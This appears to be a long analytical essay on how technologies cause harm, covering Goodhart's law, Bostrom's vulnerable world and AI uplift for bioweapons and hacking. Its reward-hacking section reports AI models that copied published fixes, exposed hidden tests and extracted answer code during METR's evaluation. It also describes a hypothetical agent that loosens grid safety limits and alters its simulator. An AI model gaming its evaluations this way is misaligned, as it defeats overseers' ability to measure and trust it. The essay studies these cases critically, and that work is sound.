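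Fear of very advanced AI could change how AI is developed before very advanced AI exists. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to change how companies build it or governments regulate it. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 was a small step of this kind, but a six-week delay by one company falls well short of a social singularity.

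The criticism is fair, but Jedlička overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues consider checks and balances, explain why they might fail, and briefly discuss protest. Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance succeeds. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the textile machines stayed. The farm labourers had more success, since Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička himself says that current protests against AI are too small to stop its spread, and that gradual disempowerment could go on for a long time before any revolt.

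In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won a contract that stops studios from forcing them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. Jedlička cites the strike as an example of resistance, a form of negative feedback that Jedlička says the theory leaves out. But the strike also fits Kulveit and colleagues' account. The writers won because studios still needed them to write scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that source of power. If they are right, people have the best chance of winning such limits while employers and governments still depend on their work.

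## Systems that pursue a measure in place of the goal

Winner described organisations whose purposes changed gradually. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worried about machines that have the wrong purpose from the start. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that before starting a machine that acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

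Wiener's simplest example is a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The owner could go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsellable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. The bottle factory is the more useful example because it shows that even simple machinery can cause this kind of harm if it runs fast and unattended.

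### How a measure and a goal come apart

Most goals are hard to measure, so people choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually rises and falls with the goal. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual version of Goodhart's law is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

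Suppose a school wants well-educated pupils and measures their test scores. It can move hours each week from music, sport and free reading to test practice. The first hour of practice adds 8 points to the average score, the second adds 4, and each further hour adds half as much as the one before. A point on the test is worth one point of education. But pupils lose 1 point of education from the first hour taken from other activities and 2 from the second, and the loss doubles with each further hour.

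| Hours moved | Test score | Education gained from practice | Education lost elsewhere | Net change in education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 58 | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| 2 | 62 | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| 3 | 64 | 14 | 7 | +7 |
| 4 | 65 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 65.5 | 15.5 | 31 | −15.5 |

A head teacher who tried one hour and then two would see both scores and education improve, and so would have good reason to trust the scores. But from the third hour on, scores would keep rising while education got worse.

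*Embedded Agency* (2019) reports four kinds of failure that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished within Goodhart's law. The school's failure is the "extremal" kind, in which pursuing the proxy hard leads to unusual situations where it no longer tracks the goal. The "regressional" kind is milder. A basketball coach who picks players only by height will get fairly good players, but not the best ones. In the "causal" kind, the proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In the "adversarial" kind, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose.

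The severity of the regressional kind depends on how the errors in the measure are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest scorers are still good, but less good than their scores suggest. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge values of G, the very highest scores mostly reflect error. Among those scores, a higher M even tends to go with a lower G, which a test on ordinary cases can miss completely.

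### Why value can fall without limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out the conditions under which pursuing an incomplete objective must end badly. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each one. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also rises with each attribute, so at some point getting more of one attribute means accepting less of another. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and raises the proxy as far as it can.

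They prove in their first theorem that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little to raise an attribute in the proxy, and would therefore keep making changes.

The lowest possible value may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which it is not. For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact. Here, this roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If some omitted attribute can also fall low enough, full optimisation leaves the person with utility of u or less. Since u can be any number, the loss has no limit if the attribute can fall indefinitely.

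In the school example, the gains from practice can never total more than 16 points, but the losses double with each hour moved, so moving ten hours would leave pupils about 1,007 points worse off. A real school would run out of music lessons before then, which would limit the damage.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website recommends content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these four the proxy included, total utility eventually fell below its starting level. The theorem holds for any method of optimisation, but it assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system never stops early.

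Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that dropping these assumptions helps. The robot could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, though designers would find this hard to arrange for attributes they haven't listed. Or a person could keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. Revising works if the robot doesn't waste resources or block the revisions, and if it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, which Wiener's bottle factory does not.

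### Quotas and bureaucracies

People were gaming measures long before AI. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how French officials in Hanoi, who feared plague, began paying for dead rats in 1902. When the corpses piled up, they paid for tails instead. Residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, and some people bred rats. After the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their stock, and the city had more rats than ever.

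John and colleagues argue that one mechanism, "proxy failure", explains this and dozens of other cases, including body counts in the Vietnam War and officials who follow rules for their own sake. Proxy failure requires that someone reward or select people or other things by a proxy for the goal, and that there be ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. Both conditions held at Wells Fargo, an American bank that wanted loyal customers and gave its branch staff sales quotas. Between 2009 and 2016, staff opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised.

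These are all failures, so they can't show how often proxies fail. John and colleagues accept that the pressure does not always lead to failure. Better evidence comes from Chicago, where the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for suspicious patterns in pupils' answers. They estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to changes in incentives. So the harm seems smaller where the pressure is weaker. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) finds the same pattern in a simulation, where tougher competition discourages or removes those who serve the goal, but a simulation is weak evidence that corruption is inevitable.

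### Companies as an earlier case

Some writers think companies are the most powerful example of systems that pursue a measure in place of the goal. Elon Musk had warned of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. In a BuzzFeed essay of December 2017, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang replied that people had already built machines that single-minded and remorseless, and that "we just call them corporations" (quoted in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*). He also finds it ironic that people want to align AI with human goals when nobody did so for Facebook or Amazon (reproduced in Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang*). *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) develops a similar comparison by another novelist, Charles Stross, and suggests that expecting ethics from a company may be like expecting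 restraint from a machine built to make paperclips.

Chiang suggested that technology executives fear AI because they see their own behaviour in it. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) objects that this has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one. The objection is right, and Chiang's comparison between companies and AI may even weaken his case for dismissing the fear. If companies already do harm by pursuing an incomplete objective, a faster and more capable system could do more.

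Companies differ from machines in ways that limit the harm. They consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists, as Wells Fargo staff did in 2013. They are also subject to law, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and $3 billion in a settlement in 2020. Both checks were slow, and Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over the scandal, so thousands had taken part. Still, when a company needs thousands of people to cooperate, any of them may expose it. Developers can train an AI model to refuse harmful requests, but copies of the same model will tend to all refuse or all comply.

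### Reward hacking

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) groups the rat tails with the health-cost algorithm from *Unsafe at any AUC*, although nobody gamed the algorithm. It predicted costs well, but cost was a poor measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied it in 2019, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. At the risk score that automatically qualified patients to be considered for extra care, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients above that score from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a measure that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

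Current AI models do something closer to what the residents of Hanoi did. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting how it is evaluated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the models it studied as too weak to actively manipulate a proxy measure, but suggests that later ones might. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes AI agents that were supposed to repair software from a bug report. Some found the published repair and copied it, so they passed the tests without showing that they could repair the software themselves.

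Reinforcement learning (training by reward) seems to make this more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found substantially more hacking in R1-Zero, which had been trained with heavy reinforcement learning. That is only one pair of models, so the result is suggestive at best. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models exploited stated rewards even without training on the task, and calls this a structural consequence of optimising proxies. But those models had already had plenty of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

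METR (2026) ran into the problem in June 2026 while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it put code in its submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

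| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the last figure is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models rested on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. A time horizon is itself a proxy for what a model can do, so cheating makes it harder to tell how dangerous the model is.

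### Whether the remedies hold

Developers can reduce reward hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) changed how much credit training gave to each attempt, which cut the rate of hacking from 79.0 to 18.1 per cent in one small model and from 75.2 to 16.0 per cent in another. Both models became better at programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models with a line in the prompt that encouraged them to use a loophole. They used it nearly every time in training, but almost never after the researchers removed the line. The habit depended on the prompt, so a different prompt might bring it back.

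Xiaomi combined several measures for MiMo-V2.6, including removing leaked solutions and auditing the model throughout training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) acknowledges testing its method on only one model and mainly one set of coding tasks, with few labelled examples. None of this work shows that a remedy will keep working as models become more capable.

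The rate of detected cheating is also a proxy. If developers train a model to lower that rate, the model may cheat less or may hide its cheating better. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed far less bad behaviour.

Most reward hacking so far has done little harm, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a proxy can be hacked is not enough to predict whether the result will be good or bad. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that reward hacking becomes catastrophic when a sufficiently capable AI pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. In its hypothetical example, an AI agent maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Most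 outages happen because protective equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, neither of which a less capable agent could do.

A theorem by Marklund and colleagues gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain. In the simplest case, this minimum is D/p bits, where p is the chance that any particular outcome is achievable and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designer wants safety at least half the time, and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is manageable. But the researchers think the real requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

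So the argument depends on how rare safe outcomes are and on how well an AI can infer from one outcome whether a similar one is acceptable. Marklund and colleagues treat such inference only in a simplified form. Their practical advice to limit how hard the system optimises is sound whether or not the argument holds. One way to do this is to end training early, which in the school example would mean stopping after two hours.

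### Leaded petrol and Three Mile Island

Leaded petrol fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model if profit is the proxy, public welfare is the goal and lead in children's blood is one of the omitted attributes. John and colleagues list profit as a market's proxy for prosperity. But Ethyl's owners wanted profit for its own sake and got it, so for them the measure did not fail. Calling profit a proxy here mostly restates the idea of an external cost. Charging a factory $40 a tonne for its pollution, for example, adds an omitted attribute to the owner's objective.

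The accident at Three Mile Island seems a closer fit, but only a partial one. The operators wanted enough water in the core and judged this by the level in the pressuriser, but the gauge was already misleading when they cut the flow of water. Nobody earned a reward for a good reading or looked for ways to produce one. The remedy was a better measure, and American regulators later required reactors to have instruments that give clearer warning of a poorly cooled core.

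A better measure also removed most of the bias in the health-cost algorithm. In Hanoi, though, officials changed the measure from corpses to tails, and people found a new way around it. Poor measures can therefore cause harm in almost any technology, but new measures keep failing only where something searches or selects for a high score, as sales staff with quotas and companies competing for profit do. Pursuit of a measure is a narrower cause than Ellul's efficiency and easier to test. It does not explain the reactor accident and adds little to the explanation of leaded petrol, but it applies directly to AI because developers train models by rewarding whatever scores well.

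## Destructive power in more hands

The causes described so far can all lead to harm that nobody wants, but Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about the few people who want to cause harm. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine, he pointed out that building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information. He expected that using genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would take little besides knowledge, so individuals and small groups could do damage that had once required a government. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

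Joy also feared these technologies because an engineered germ, unlike a bomb, can multiply. Another reason was that companies develop the technologies for profit, so useful and dangerous work goes on in the same laboratories, whereas governments could keep weapons research in a few guarded places. Joy thought it lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs during a 17-year campaign, had not been a molecular biologist.

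Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which people would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue certain kinds of knowledge. The American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him, but he admitted that checking on commercial research would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and that people would lose some privacy. His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought a breakthrough towards machines that build things atom by atom was likely within 20 years, but it has not happened. Biology did become far cheaper, with the cost of reading a human genome falling from about $95 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 two decades later.

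### Bostrom's urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) generalises this worry by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

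His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

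- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop a small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
- No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, with an imaginary example of each:

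| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can devastate civilisation | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating ability | "Safe first strike": whichever superpower attacks first survives |
| 2b | Very many people gain from small harms that add up to devastation | "Worse global warming": the planet warms by 15°C or more instead of about 3°C |
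| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the Earth |

Rivalry, external costs and late discovery explain most of the entries in this table. Only "easy nukes" adds a new cause, because its danger comes from the number of people who have the power to cause mass destruction, even if hardly any of them would use it.

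Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false. Experts have been wrong before. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million. Physicists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

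### Small chances and many people

Part of the danger of "easy nukes" comes from the number of people or governments that could use them. If N of them can cause a catastrophe, and each independently does so in a given year with probability p, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If only a share s of attempts succeed, and p is instead the yearly probability that each makes an attempt, the chance is 1 − (1 − ps)^N.

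| Who has the ability | Yearly chance that each one tries | Attempts that succeed | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 governments | 1 in 1,000 | All | 1% |
| 1 million people | 1 in 1 million | All | 63% |
| 1 million people | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 10 million people | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 9.5% |

Each person in the second row is a thousand times less likely to try than a government in the first, yet the overall risk is more than 60 times as high. In the third row, defences or the difficulty of the task make 99 attempts in 100 fail, which brings the risk back to 1 per cent a year, or about 39 per cent over 50 years. If the number of capable people doubles every five years, the success rate has to halve every five years to keep the risk steady.

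Nobody knows the real value of p for an attack meant to kill millions. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. But people with the necessary skills may have more to lose than the average person. Attackers also copy one another, so one successful attack could lead to several more.

Guns provide a small-scale test. After a man shot and killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 650,000 guns. There had been 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years before the ban, and then there were none for almost 22 years. This fits the idea that there are fewer attacks when fewer people have the means to carry them out. But such shootings are rare, and New Zealand also went 22 years without one, from 1997 to 2019,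 under looser gun laws.

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people with destructive motives would help much. If the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation with a new weapon could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, then 1,000 willing attackers would be enough in 75 per cent of cases, and 500 would be enough in about 67 per cent. His argument holds when an ability is common and easy to use. But in the third row of the table, where a single success is enough but success is rare, halving the number of people willing to try would halve the risk.

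### Whether safety keeps up with power

The physicist Michael Nielsen raises a difficulty for this reasoning in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Over the past four centuries, science has given individuals far more power, yet violence between people has declined. One explanation is that laws, shared norms and cooperation increased what Nielsen calls the supply of safety faster than technology increased the means of harm. If so, it is important to know what controls that supply and whether it can keep up when discovery gets faster.

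The decline in violence is encouraging but mostly concerns common kinds of harm. A single successful attack by a doomsday cult could do more harm than centuries of falling murder rates have prevented, and no one could have predicted it from the murder rate.

Nielsen expects people eventually to discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He admits that this is an intuition and says that whether people share it depends on their training. He suggests that physicists and chemists have a sense of how much potential is hidden in matter, while many economists do not. Describing such a recipe would be the most direct way to prove him right. He has good reason not to, since publishing one would be irresponsible, but this leaves other people unable to check his claim.

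In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen treats the world's vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, by spending a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that by 2026 biology had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost.

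He also observes that new threats can appear as fast as research advances, while defences often depend on institutions that change slowly. His model of a good defence is fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. The money paid for safer materials, alarms and compliance with building codes, not for attempts to make matches that can't burn down a house.

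In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen applies the same thought to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen thinks the power ASI would confer is a greater danger than its escape from human control, which is the focus of most discussion. The usual remedy proposed for loss of control is alignment, which means making an AI system do what people intend. But an obedient superintelligence working for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, could do as much damage as a disobedient one.

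On this view, some alignment research may add to the danger. Nielsen thinks the market would supply this kind of safety anyway, because companies and armies want AI that follows their instructions. More reliable models attract more money and speed up the development of more capable ones, which could uncover dangerous knowledge sooner. This kind of alignment does not protect the world from that knowledge. Nielsen would rather accelerate capabilities and safety together, including kinds of safety that no customer will pay for. He calls this approach "coceleration".

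An aligned AI could refuse to work on dangerous technologies, or help people defend themselves against them. Nielsen replies that others will build or modify models that don't refuse. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biological requests. This is a strong objection to relying on refusals alone, but a weaker one to alignment, because people also need to trust any AI they use for defence. The disagreement depends largely on whether models without safeguards stay well behind the best ones, and on what defenders do before those models catch up.

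### When faster growth lowers the risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, argues that faster growth can reduce the total risk from dangerous technologies. If such technologies already exist, the risk continues every year even if progress stops. Faster growth shortens the time a society spends at a dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, so that extra consumption matters less to them, they have more to lose, and they are willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk may rise at first and then fall, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

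For example, if a society faces a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe until it develops good defences, and developing them takes 100 years, the total risk is 18 per cent. If it develops them in 50 years, the total is under 10 per cent. Even if the faster pace raised the yearly risk by half, to 0.3 per cent, the total would be only 14 per cent.

The result changes if the danger comes from making each discovery rather than from living with it. A hundred discoveries that each carry a 0.2 per cent risk carry a total risk of 18 per cent, whether they take 100 years or 50. If haste doubles the risk of each one, the total rises to 33 per cent. Hidden dangers such as "surprising strangelets" work this way, because all the risk comes during the experiment. "Easy nukes" would be dangerous every year until someone found a defence, so growth could help if a defence is possible.

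The optimistic result also requires people to spend their new wealth on safety. The society in the model can choose a policy that suits it as a whole, but developers racing each other may not do so. The model does not show that AI in particular would speed up defences as much as threats, and Nielsen doubts that it would.

### Problems with the urn and with Bostrom's remedy

Real inventions depend on earlier ones, and researchers often get some warning of what they will find. In the urn metaphor, each invention is a separate draw whose colour is a complete surprise. Bostrom concedes this mismatch and suggests imagining elastic bands that link some of the balls, and textures that give a clue to their colour.

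That concession weakens the picture of people reaching in blindly, and it makes room for Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development", which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In 2024, for example, a group of scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, and called for work towards them to stop. Some of the group had done such work themselves. The order in which technologies are invented can also determine how much harm they do. A virus could devastate a population with no immunity but do little harm to one that already has a vaccine.

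If a black ball appeared anyway, Bostrom thinks stopping individuals could require extremely effective policing, and stopping states strong global governance. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears around their neck a device with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Governments might have to build it in advance, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

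Bostrom acknowledges that a despot could use the system to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to find people who live or think differently. He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, no independent state might be left to show people a better way. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. There is good reason to take them seriously, because governments killed tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century, far more than terrorists did.

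Such a system would also make many mistakes. In a world of 8 billion people, 8,000 of them attackers, even a system that caught 99.9 per cent of attackers and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000 would miss eight attackers and flag about 8 million innocent people. Missing eight may be tolerable if each could destroy part of a city, but not if each could start a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks for staff at some biology laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These would cover fewer dangers but give the state much less power.

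### What AI has done for novices and criminals

Knowing how a laboratory procedure works is not enough to carry it out, because scientists also rely on tacit skill, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 members, including trained scientists, and tried to use biological weapons several times, but no one is known to have died from those attempts. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) found that even Soviet weapons scientists needed years to reproduce at one site what colleagues were already doing at another. If tacit skill is the main obstacle, published knowledge adds less to the danger than Joy feared.

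An AI model might supply some of that skill by answering questions as problems arise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no one taught them how to do the tasks. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models had no safety filters, so filters cannot explain the results.

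Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could be due to chance, but so few people succeeded that a large effect cannot be ruled out either. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results were more favourable to AI. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. They then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They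 chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was limited. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task.

The trial supports the view that a lack of hands-on skill is a real obstacle, though five novices without AI overcame it in eight weeks. They had equipment and materials that a lone attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. The result is therefore good evidence against large claims about those models, but only weak evidence about later ones.

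The documented misuse is more worrying in computer crime, which requires no laboratory. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Another, who seemed unable to write working malicious software without AI, was selling ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. That November the company said a group it believed had Chinese state backing had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude's reports of what it had found sometimes included passwords that did not work.

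These reports come from the company whose models the attackers used, and they can't show how many of the crimes would have happened without AI. But the two criminals' cases fit the claim that AI gives individuals abilities that once took a team or years of training. The spying campaign fits it less well, because a state can already hire skilled hackers.

Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts, but no developer can do that to people who have downloaded a model's weights. At the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the best open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimate was for general ability, and the gap in hacking could be longer or shorter. A few months may be enough to fix a known flaw in widely used software, but the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months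 to develop and approve, which was a record.

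## How some dangerous technologies became safer

Steam boilers and airliners can kill many people at once, and the companies that built and ran them competed for profit. Both technologies became far safer anyway, which is the best evidence against the view that complex technologies must stay dangerous when companies compete.

### Steam boilers

In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, calls it the worst maritime disaster in American history. The following year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. Because the company had to pay when a boiler exploded, it had good reason to look for cracks and to refuse to insure owners who would not repair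 them.

The company also counted explosions. In 1880 it recorded 170 in the United States, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881). ASME gives 159 for the same year.

Inspection by an insurer protected only the people near insured boilers. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The public outcry led the state to adopt boiler rules in 1908, according to Design World, and ASME published the first edition of its national code in 1914. Some companies fought limits on steam pressure, and opponents often complained that government should not interfere in a private matter. States gradually wrote the code into law.

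By the 1990s, boilers and other pressure vessels were killing fewer than 13 people a year in North America, or 127 in a decade, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*. Relative to population, deaths had fallen about a hundredfold since 1880. Part of the decline came from electric motors, which had replaced steam engines in most factories, so fewer people worked beside a boiler. But the remaining accidents suggest that the code also helped. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports 2,686 accidents in 2000, almost none of them fatal. The chief cause was operator error or poor maintenance, and faulty design or manufacture caused only one death.

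### Commercial aviation

Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reyes calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Flying became safer while competition between airlines increased, after the United States stopped regulating air fares in 1978.

Flying has continued to become safer. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. In 2025 there were eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board, both above the five-year average, but a single crash in India accounted for 241 of the deaths. Accident totals also depend on definitions. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the UN's aviation agency,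 ICAO, reports 85 accidents in 2025, while IATA, which leaves out accidents without major damage to the aircraft, counted 51.

Better aircraft explain part of the trend. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the newest generation of airliners, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Airbus sells these aircraft, so it has an interest in the comparison. The airlines that can afford them may also train their pilots better, so design may not account for the whole difference.

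### How an accident becomes a rule

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for their approach, and they took this to mean that they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules or punish anyone, found that pilots and controllers understood such clearances differently. It learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

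The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the rules, then spelled out how low a pilot may fly after such a clearance. It also required large airliners to carry a device that warns of approaching ground. In 1976 it set up a scheme in which pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. Pilots who report a mistake usually escape a penalty if it was unintentional.

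The process has five steps:

1. Someone notices a failure, or a near miss, and reports it.
2. An investigator with no stake in the answer examines it.
3. The investigator traces it to a cause that people can change.
4. A regulator turns the finding into a rule.
5. Inspectors enforce the rule on every company, so a careful one doesn't lose business to a careless one.

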